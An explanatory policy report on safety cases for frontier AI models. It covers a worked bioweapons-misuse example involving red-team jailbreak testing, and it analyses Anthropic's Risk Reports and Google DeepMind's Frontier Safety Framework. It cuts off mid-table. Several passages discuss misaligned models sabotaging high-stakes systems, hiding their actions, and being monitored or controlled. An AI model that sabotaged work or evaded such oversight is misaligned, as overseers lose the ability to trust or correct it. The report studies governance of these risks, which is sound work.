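# Company commitments to produce and publish safety cases for frontier AI models

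## What is a safety case, and what can a company promise about one?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, took up the idea much later. *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 research plan from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, names two developers whose plans for more dangerous models already included safety cases or something like them: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. A third developer, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took up the term in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an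 "aspirational north star", which commits the company to working toward them more than to producing one.

Companies have promised quite different things under this one name, and several other documents look like safety cases without being any such thing.

### The parts of a safety case

Writers on AI tend to borrow their definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. As quoted by the AI Security Institute, the standard calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the system's safety in a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four parts. The objective, or top claim, defines what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the developer claims that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or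 more. The argument is a hierarchy of smaller claims which, if all true, imply the top one. Evidence, such as test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers, supports the smallest claims. The scope states the setting in which the case holds, including the version of the model, its safeguards, its users and the period covered. The sketch allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tools, and for some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

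The top claim in a safety case has to concern an outcome. If a developer shows only that it ran the best available tests or followed every rule in a manual, it has described a process, which Buhl and colleagues do not count as a safety case. They also presume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a missing test counts against release.

British nuclear operators were the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant checking a design against fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies examine their own hazards, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Britain has had safety case regulations for offshore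 installations since 1992. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, and aerospace companies and makers of autonomous vehicles also use them for internal decisions. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to evidence. Most practitioners think the method works, but there is little hard evidence that it does, and some critics think it creates false confidence.

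In these industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly sketched a narrower justification that starts once the model is finished.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants to offer the public an AI assistant it has built over the internet, while keeping the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers. Tests on a version without safeguards show that the model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

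That result rules out the easiest argument, that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an inability case. The other kind of safety case it describes for misuse is a control case, in which the developer argues that safeguards stop people from using that skill to do harm. Our company needs a control case. The example below is a simplified version, with invented numbers, of a much longer one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

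- Top claim: with its safeguards on, and with the weights on the company's servers, the assistant adds no more than 20 expected deaths a year from biological weapons made by novices.
  - Sub-claim on present strength: the safeguards now make dangerous help so slow to extract that the added risk is under that limit.
  - Sub-claim on upkeep: the company will keep the safeguards that strong, or restrict access before the risk passes the limit.

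To support the sub-claim on present strength, the company asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps a novice would need help with. It then pays a red team to get round the safeguards and obtain answers to those requests. The company records how many requests each member gets answered and how long that takes. It feeds the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which combines estimates of how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the chance of success for any given amount of time.

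In its simplest form the sum is

added deaths per year = N × D × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of attempts a year, D the average number of deaths if one succeeds, p₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the safeguarded assistant available, and p₀ the chance without it. Take 50 attempts, 10,000 deaths, a p₀ of one in 100,000 and a p₁ of one in 50,000. The assistant then adds 5 expected deaths a year, and the claim holds. If the true p₁ is double the estimate, the figure is 15 and the claim still holds. If it is triple, the figure is 25 and the claim fails. (Without any safeguards, and with a p₁ of one in 1,000, it would be 495.)

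The safety case therefore depends heavily on whether the estimate of p₁ is cautious, and the company has to argue for that too. It has to show that the red team's members were more skilled than the novices they stood in for, that their requests represented what a real attacker would ask, and that the model behaved in the test as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues treat each of these as a separate claim that needs its own support.

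No test before release can settle the sub-claim on upkeep, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that defeat the safeguards. Much of the evidence would be about the company rather than the model. It would include continued red-teaming after release, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a record of how fast the company fixes them. Clymer and colleagues also have the developer forecast the risk far enough ahead to leave time to react, using one month as an arbitrary placeholder.

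The example leaves out expert attackers and people who steal the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so a complete safety case would also need claims about security and a claim that no other route to harm matters.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

An evaluation result is a single piece of evidence. For example, a finding that the red team needed 40 hours per request might be reassuring or alarming, depending on how patient novices are.

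A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report test results and safeguards. It could include all the evidence in the example above and still leave readers to judge whether it is enough. Feakins and colleagues observe that developers present their case for risk reduction only implicitly in such documents. Reviewers therefore lack an explicit argument to check for mistakes.

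A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from all its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In a safety case, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it meets the framework's requirements. Buhl and colleagues say the developer must also show why meeting those requirements keeps the risk acceptable. This matters because a company can fully comply with a framework that is itself inadequate.

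### Thresholds and if-then commitments

Safety cases take time and money, and Buhl and colleagues recommend them for the highest-risk systems, so someone has to decide when a model is risky enough to need one. Most frameworks handle this with an if-then commitment. The company names a dangerous ability in advance and says what protections it will have in place if a model turns out to have it. If the protections are not ready, the company delays release and, if necessary, development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the ability a tripwire, though the more common term is capability threshold.

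In Karnofsky's main example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. People who expect models to gain this ability next year can sign such a commitment, and so can people who expect they never will, because the second group expects it to require little more than testing.

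The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could produce a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, more often, written questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Inability cases are therefore easy to make while models are weak and get harder to make as models improve. Developers can leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold.

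METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks, and nine of the frameworks include capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finds that the thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. One of the thresholds at G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, concerns helping someone with only an introductory biology background, while Microsoft's "high" level also covers helping a PhD-level expert develop a novel weapon.

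In an if-then commitment, the promised action matters as much as the threshold that triggers it. A company can promise specific protections, or it can promise a safety case, which is more flexible and suits a future model whose proper safeguards nobody can yet specify. Outsiders can check whether listed protections are in place, but someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, and the company chooses who does unless it has said otherwise.

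### The Seoul commitments

Many companies wrote frameworks after promising governments that they would. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and METR reports that four more joined later.

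The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they chose them. They would develop and deploy models further only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to tell the public how they carry out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their assessments.

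In the text, the signatories promise to judge the residual risk but not to produce a safety case. They can judge that risk without writing out an argument that a particular model is safe enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but a framework is not a published safety case. It can also be hard to hold a company to its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

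### Four promises

A company that says it will "make a safety case" may be promising to write the document, to make a decision depend on it, to have outsiders review it, or to publish it. A promise to write one doesn't imply any of the other three. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made similar distinctions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists unverified safety claims, missing safety evidence before release, and the lack of power to stop a deployment as separate gaps in the country's arrangements.

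The least demanding promise is to write a safety case. If the company in the example promises only this, it can finish the case a month after release and still keep its word. Writing the case may still help, since people who have to spell out an argument sometimes notice a flaw in it.

A document gates a decision when the company may not make the decision until someone has approved the document. The decision might be public release, internal deployment (use of the model inside the company that built it) or the next stage of training. Someone must also have the power to refuse. In the process that Buhl and colleagues sketch for companies, one team writes the case, a separate internal team reviews it and senior managers decide. A nuclear operator needs a regulator's approval at that point, whereas an AI company acting on a voluntary promise needs only its own managers' approval, unless it has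 given someone else the power to refuse.

External review means assessment by people outside the company, and its value depends on what they see and when. Reviewers who receive only the finished text can test its logic but cannot judge how good the red team was. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, raises a more basic problem, which is that no outsider can currently confirm that the system under inspection is the one the company runs, or that the test transcripts are complete. External review is also not a gate, since the company may release the assistant even if reviewers strongly object to its safety case.

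Publishing a safety case lets people the company did not choose look for errors in it. Safety cases in other industries are not always fully public, and regulators there can refuse a licence whether or not the public has read them. Some secrecy is justified in a safety case about biological weapons, because the requests and the jailbreaks that worked would help an attacker. But leaving out these details can also remove the evidence for a sub-claim, so that readers have only the company's assurance that the evidence exists. A company that promises to publish therefore needs to specify how much of the argument it will publish, and whether it will do so before or after the decision.

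## What does Anthropic promise to publish?

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that only its own staff can use. The promise is part of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The current text appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still called it the latest version on 6 November. A few days later, the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was the August Risk Report, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

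Anthropic does not call this document a safety case. It now promises to publish a good deal but makes very few promises to wait, which is nearly the reverse of its position in 2024.

### From Capability Reports to Risk Reports

In version 2 of its policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates this commitment. Version 2 also introduced two documents to help decision makers judge whether the company had met this condition. A Capability Report gathered the evidence on how close a model was to the capability thresholds, and a Safeguards Report assessed whether the protections were good enough.

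Anthropic wrote that safety case methods had inspired its new way of assessing models and safeguards. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, it required staff to argue that each model was still far enough from the thresholds, which is effectively an inability case, though not called one. The public would see much less than the decision makers. Anthropic promised on its policy page to release key information about its tests and deployments, without sensitive details, and the changelog describes a public page with overviews of past reports.

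Anthropic came closest to promising a full safety case in its rules for models that can do AI research. Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI development. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to develop an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. In its summary of this requirement, Anthropic promises to develop the case but doesn't mention publishing it.

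That summary dates from 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published an external version of the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February as well.

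Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole arrangement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of the company's pledge to pause.

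Version 3 is better for readers of safety documents because Anthropic now has to publish an assessment of all its public models on a schedule, whether or not any of them has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise that it would hold a model back until the risk was acceptable, no matter what its competitors did.

### When a report is due, and which models it covers

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, unlike system cards. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4 so that its staff would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. A report may mention later events, but Anthropic does not promise to cover them completely. If reports are six months apart and the coverage date is a month before publication, the latest report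 could describe a situation seven months old just before the next one comes out.

Every model open to the public on the coverage date belongs in the report. A model in use only inside the company belongs there if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined two things about it:

- it could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, or from automated research;
- those risks significantly exceed the risks of the models in earlier Risk Reports.

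High-stakes misalignment here means that a model with wide access to sensitive systems might sabotage them in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

This test does not cover biological and chemical weapons. If an internal model were far better than its predecessors at designing a pathogen, and no more worrying in other ways, Anthropic could leave it out of its reports until release. The test also depends on what Anthropic "has determined", and the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to decide.

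Anthropic also promises updates between Risk Reports, which can be six months apart. Each update analyses the risks of a single model. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish an update after determining that a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. The earlier analysis may be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. An update can be short, because the rules on contents, approval and redaction apply only to Risk Reports.

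### What a report has to contain

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain which catastrophic risks it considers and how it chose them. For each model, it must give the test results and other evidence, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk from each threat and reach an overall assessment. The estimate must be of absolute risk, so Anthropic cannot dismiss a serious danger by arguing that its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

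In the report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous one and any Roadmap goals it missed. If it began using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to the description or record the departure, usually in the next report. This partly addresses the sub-claim about upkeep in the bioweapons example.

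Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. But it sets no limit on the risk in advance, whereas the top claim of a safety case would. Anthropic could report a substantial risk of catastrophe, argue that the benefits outweighed it, and still comply with every rule on what a report must contain. It also doesn't have to put a number on the risk, although it introduced Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk".

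The company may also defend a decision on grounds of marginal risk, arguing that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. If it does so while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must explain in the report what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also describe the benefits of carrying on and its own efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

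### Who approves a report, and what they can take out

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, other employees look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. It then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Afterwards they send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from management and elect some of the company's directors.

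The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

None of this requires Anthropic to hold a model's release until a Risk Report covers it. For example, Anthropic can release a model in March and cover it in a report in June. A release may well wait for some internal document, though, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

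Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers or preserve someone's privacy, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Their number matters because they are best placed to object if the public version hides too much. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text, but they now get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some very sensitive information needs to stay among fewer people.

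### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic says it will "work toward" comprehensive, public review of its reports, but it is obliged to arrange a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to meet this threshold. One is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one year. For example, suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. The effective scale of their models would then grow 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so the threshold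 would be growth of about 81 times in a single year.

Anthropic has to observe or expect this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

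Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it narrows the circumstances in which the company has to involve outsiders.

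A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits so much important information that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition.

So Anthropic doesn't have to arrange a review of a fully public report on a highly capable model, which seems reasonable because anyone can review the report. It also doesn't have to arrange one for a heavily redacted report on models it considers less capable. This second exemption is harder to defend, because Anthropic may have redacted the evidence that a model is below the threshold, and the public then has to take its word that no review is due.

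METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the August report, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, records the company's uncertain view that this model has not met it. Both statements can be true, but the duty to arrange a review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and it is unclear whether a report on today's models would trigger it. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

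The redaction condition looks easier to satisfy. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A Risk Report with similar gaps would probably count as significantly redacted. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

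The Trust could settle the matter by requesting an external review. Since version 3.2 of the policy (April 2026), it can do this for all or part of any Risk Report, however capable the models are, though the review may be private. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. But the policy gives it no general power to stop a release, and the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

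### Who counts as an independent reviewer

Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways in which such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic would exclude a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. The rules on financial interests and personal ties are fairly strict, but the rule on commercial dependence is looser, since a group that earns most of its income from AI developers could still qualify.

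In a mandatory review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may split the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. It can withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not material that is merely sensitive. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning, and whether the public redactions are justified. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

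The executives approve the report before it reaches the board, so reviewers on this timetable would normally comment on a decision the company had already made. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may eventually require it.

Reviews outside the mandatory process can have weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's terms for mandatory reviews include no such veto.

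Anthropic has since gone further than version 3.4 of the policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary and unilateral.

### The "strong argument" that Anthropic only recommends

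The policy does include something much closer to a safety case, as a recommendation to the whole industry. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside a "strong argument" that any frontier developer should be able to make.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What the recommended argument should show |
|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present protections | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights |
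| Models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same holds for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned models could commit serious sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
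| Models automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve red-teaming and report the findings | No user, state-backed team or company insider gains significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

The claims in the last column are about outcomes, as the top claim of a safety case must be, while those in the middle column are mostly about what the company will do. Anthropic could carry out its whole plan for automated research and still be unable to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse a model. It acknowledges this, writing of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

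Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it. It does not say the same for new weapons or automated research, where the recommendations are more demanding. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. The recommended argument would probably need security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, whereas Anthropic promises to complete research projects on extreme security.

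Anthropic has, in effect, split the old affirmative case into two parts. It must still describe misalignment risks and its protections against them, and it must now publish that description. Arguing convincingly that models will not commit catastrophic sabotage used to be a duty too, but is now a recommendation to all developers. Where relevant, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it is following that recommendation, so readers should at least learn of any shortfall it admits. However, an appendix requires Anthropic to make a strong argument if it is clearly ahead of every competitor in developing a highly capable model.

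Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer that third parties govern all frontier developers and decide which arguments are adequate, but until that happens, it judges its own arguments.

In the middle column, Anthropic's plan for automated research includes external review of its Risk Reports but doesn't mention the redaction condition. This could mislead a quick reader. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the condition presumably still applies.

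### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Much of the middle column depends on the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, at the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals. The policy requires the company to maintain a Roadmap, publish a redacted version and report whether it meets the goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" weakening one simply because it cannot achieve it.

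According to its log of changes, Anthropic met one of its goals almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. In 24 comparisons on biological weapons safeguards, its automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once, and it took a day or two, while the humans had taken weeks or months. However, Anthropic moved the deadline for part of its security research from May to September to focus on more immediate improvements.

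Anthropic retired its main alignment goal in October 2026. It had checked samples of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. The retired goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, had included a promise to audit risky internal models within a reasonable period after deployment, but the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow a temporary internal deployment before the audit was complete.

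The most relevant remaining goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by the models themselves. Its target date is 1 January 2027. Anthropic expected to finish most of its goals by the time automated research arrived, which it thought plausible "as soon as early 2027". It made its November determination before then, though the determination was based on future models.

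### An example with an internal model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The rules on internal models have become more important since then, because the public will mostly depend on them to learn about Anthropic's strongest systems while the pause lasts.

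Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 February, so the next is due between 1 May and 1 August. It then builds a model that is much better than earlier models at working unsupervised and hiding what it does.

- On 1 March, employees begin using the model to write code and run experiments. Anthropic need not announce this.
- On 20 March, Anthropic determines that the model could pose misalignment risks significantly beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. It now has 30 days.
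- By 19 April, it must publish an analysis of the model's relevant risks. Employees have been using the model for seven weeks.
- On 15 July, it publishes the next Risk Report, with a coverage date of 15 June. If the model is still in use on that date, the report must cover it in full, even though the April update has already discussed it. The report must also examine the decision to deploy it in March.

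The 30 days run from the determination, so if Anthropic did not make one until 1 June, it would have until 1 July to publish. Anthropic would have difficulty delaying the determination that long if the model were doing large-scale, fully autonomous research, because under the policy such models automatically count as risky enough to require a Risk Report.

Anthropic would not have to publish the strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage, unless the appendix on competitors applied. It would not have to name the model either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls one model "Model 2". Anthropic could also introduce a slightly better internal model in May without another update, if the new risks did not significantly exceed those it had analysed in April.

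Outside review would be required only if the Trust asked for it, or if the model crossed the automated-research threshold and the July report was significantly redacted. In the second case, if the executives sent the report to the board and the Trust on 8 July, the reviewers would have it by 15 July. Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments by 14 August, more than five months after its employees started using the model.

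## What does Google DeepMind promise?

Google DeepMind promises to write a safety case when a model reaches one of its main capability thresholds, and to delay some uses of the model until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk. It does not promise to have outsiders review the safety case or to publish it. Anthropic promises more about publication than about delaying use.

Google makes these promises in its Frontier Safety Framework. The current version appears to be 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. It was still the latest version on Google DeepMind's list in July, and in October the company was still using a type of threshold that this version introduced.

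### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, these levels at first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

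Version 2.0, published in February 2025, made the safety case a regular step before release. Google would review one before externally launching a model that had reached a relevant level.

Version 3.0 (September 2025) extended this step to some uses inside the company. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically could be dangerous even if only Google's staff used it. Google would probably use such a model in its own development work, where it might act in ways nobody had directed.

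Google announced version 3.1, which slightly changed the role of the safety case, in a two-sentence note added to the same post. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of a safety case", and the internal body had to find that case adequate. Under version 3.1, the body has to find the residual risk acceptable, using an assessment that a safety case supplements. The new wording no longer clearly requires the body to find the safety case adequate, so in principle it could accept the risk despite a weak one. This may make little difference in practice, because the body still has to consider the safety case. Google has also dropped the word "reliably" from its statement that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks.

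### How a model comes to need a safety case

For a new frontier model, the steps in version 3.1 are as follows.

1. Before anyone outside Google gets the model, staff run early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users might add.
2. If the results cross an alert threshold, set slightly below a Critical Capability Level, Google works out how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan.
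3. If Google concludes that the model has reached the level, staff develop safeguards and test how well they hold up.
4. Staff write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
5. They add a safety case to that assessment.
6. An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The uses that depend on its approval may begin only if it agrees.
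7. After release, Google may revise the safety case in light of incidents and other new information. Any material revision goes back to the governance body.

The first two steps have already happened for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in which a Google model attempted hacking puzzles ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty. Eight other challenges tested whether the model could help an attacker with reconnaissance, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. The model crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers but did not reach the Critical Capability Level.

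When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google does not always have to add safeguards. If it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical capability level, it may update the threshold instead. This is reasonable if the test was much easier than a real attack, but it lets Google change its own threshold after a model has crossed it.

Google has also narrowed the conditions for testing updated models. Under version 3.0, it would reassess a model that had gained meaningful new abilities or improved materially. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A much better version of an old model could therefore avoid a full assessment if Google thought its earlier reasoning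 still held.

### What the safety case has to show

Google rightly defines a safety case in terms of an outcome, as "an assessable argument showing how severe risks" linked to a model's Critical Capability Levels "have been reduced to an acceptable level".

The definition doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Google would have to argue that releasing a model increases the likelihood of harm by an acceptably small amount, but the framework sets no numerical limit like the one in the bioweapons example. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every estimate in a safety case and still disagree about whether it succeeds. Google says that its judgements will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

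For misuse, Google may base its safety case on how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' models already allow. For risks from automated research or misalignment, it may consider how well the safeguards work against the model, given its abilities, and whether the model tends to misbehave.

The safety case covers only what Google calls deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse requests and monitoring its use. Google judges the protection of the model's weights separately, using the RAND security scale that Anthropic also uses. For the misuse levels, it recommends Security Level 2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It recommends Level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and Level 4 for one that automates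 that research. However, Google can accept weaker security if it judges that adequate. A reader of the safety case alone might not learn how easily someone could steal the model and remove the safeguards that the argument depends on.

### Which decisions wait for approval

Google has five Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, two lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels.

| Threshold | What a model at this threshold can do | What waits for approval | Safety case |
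|---|---|---|---|
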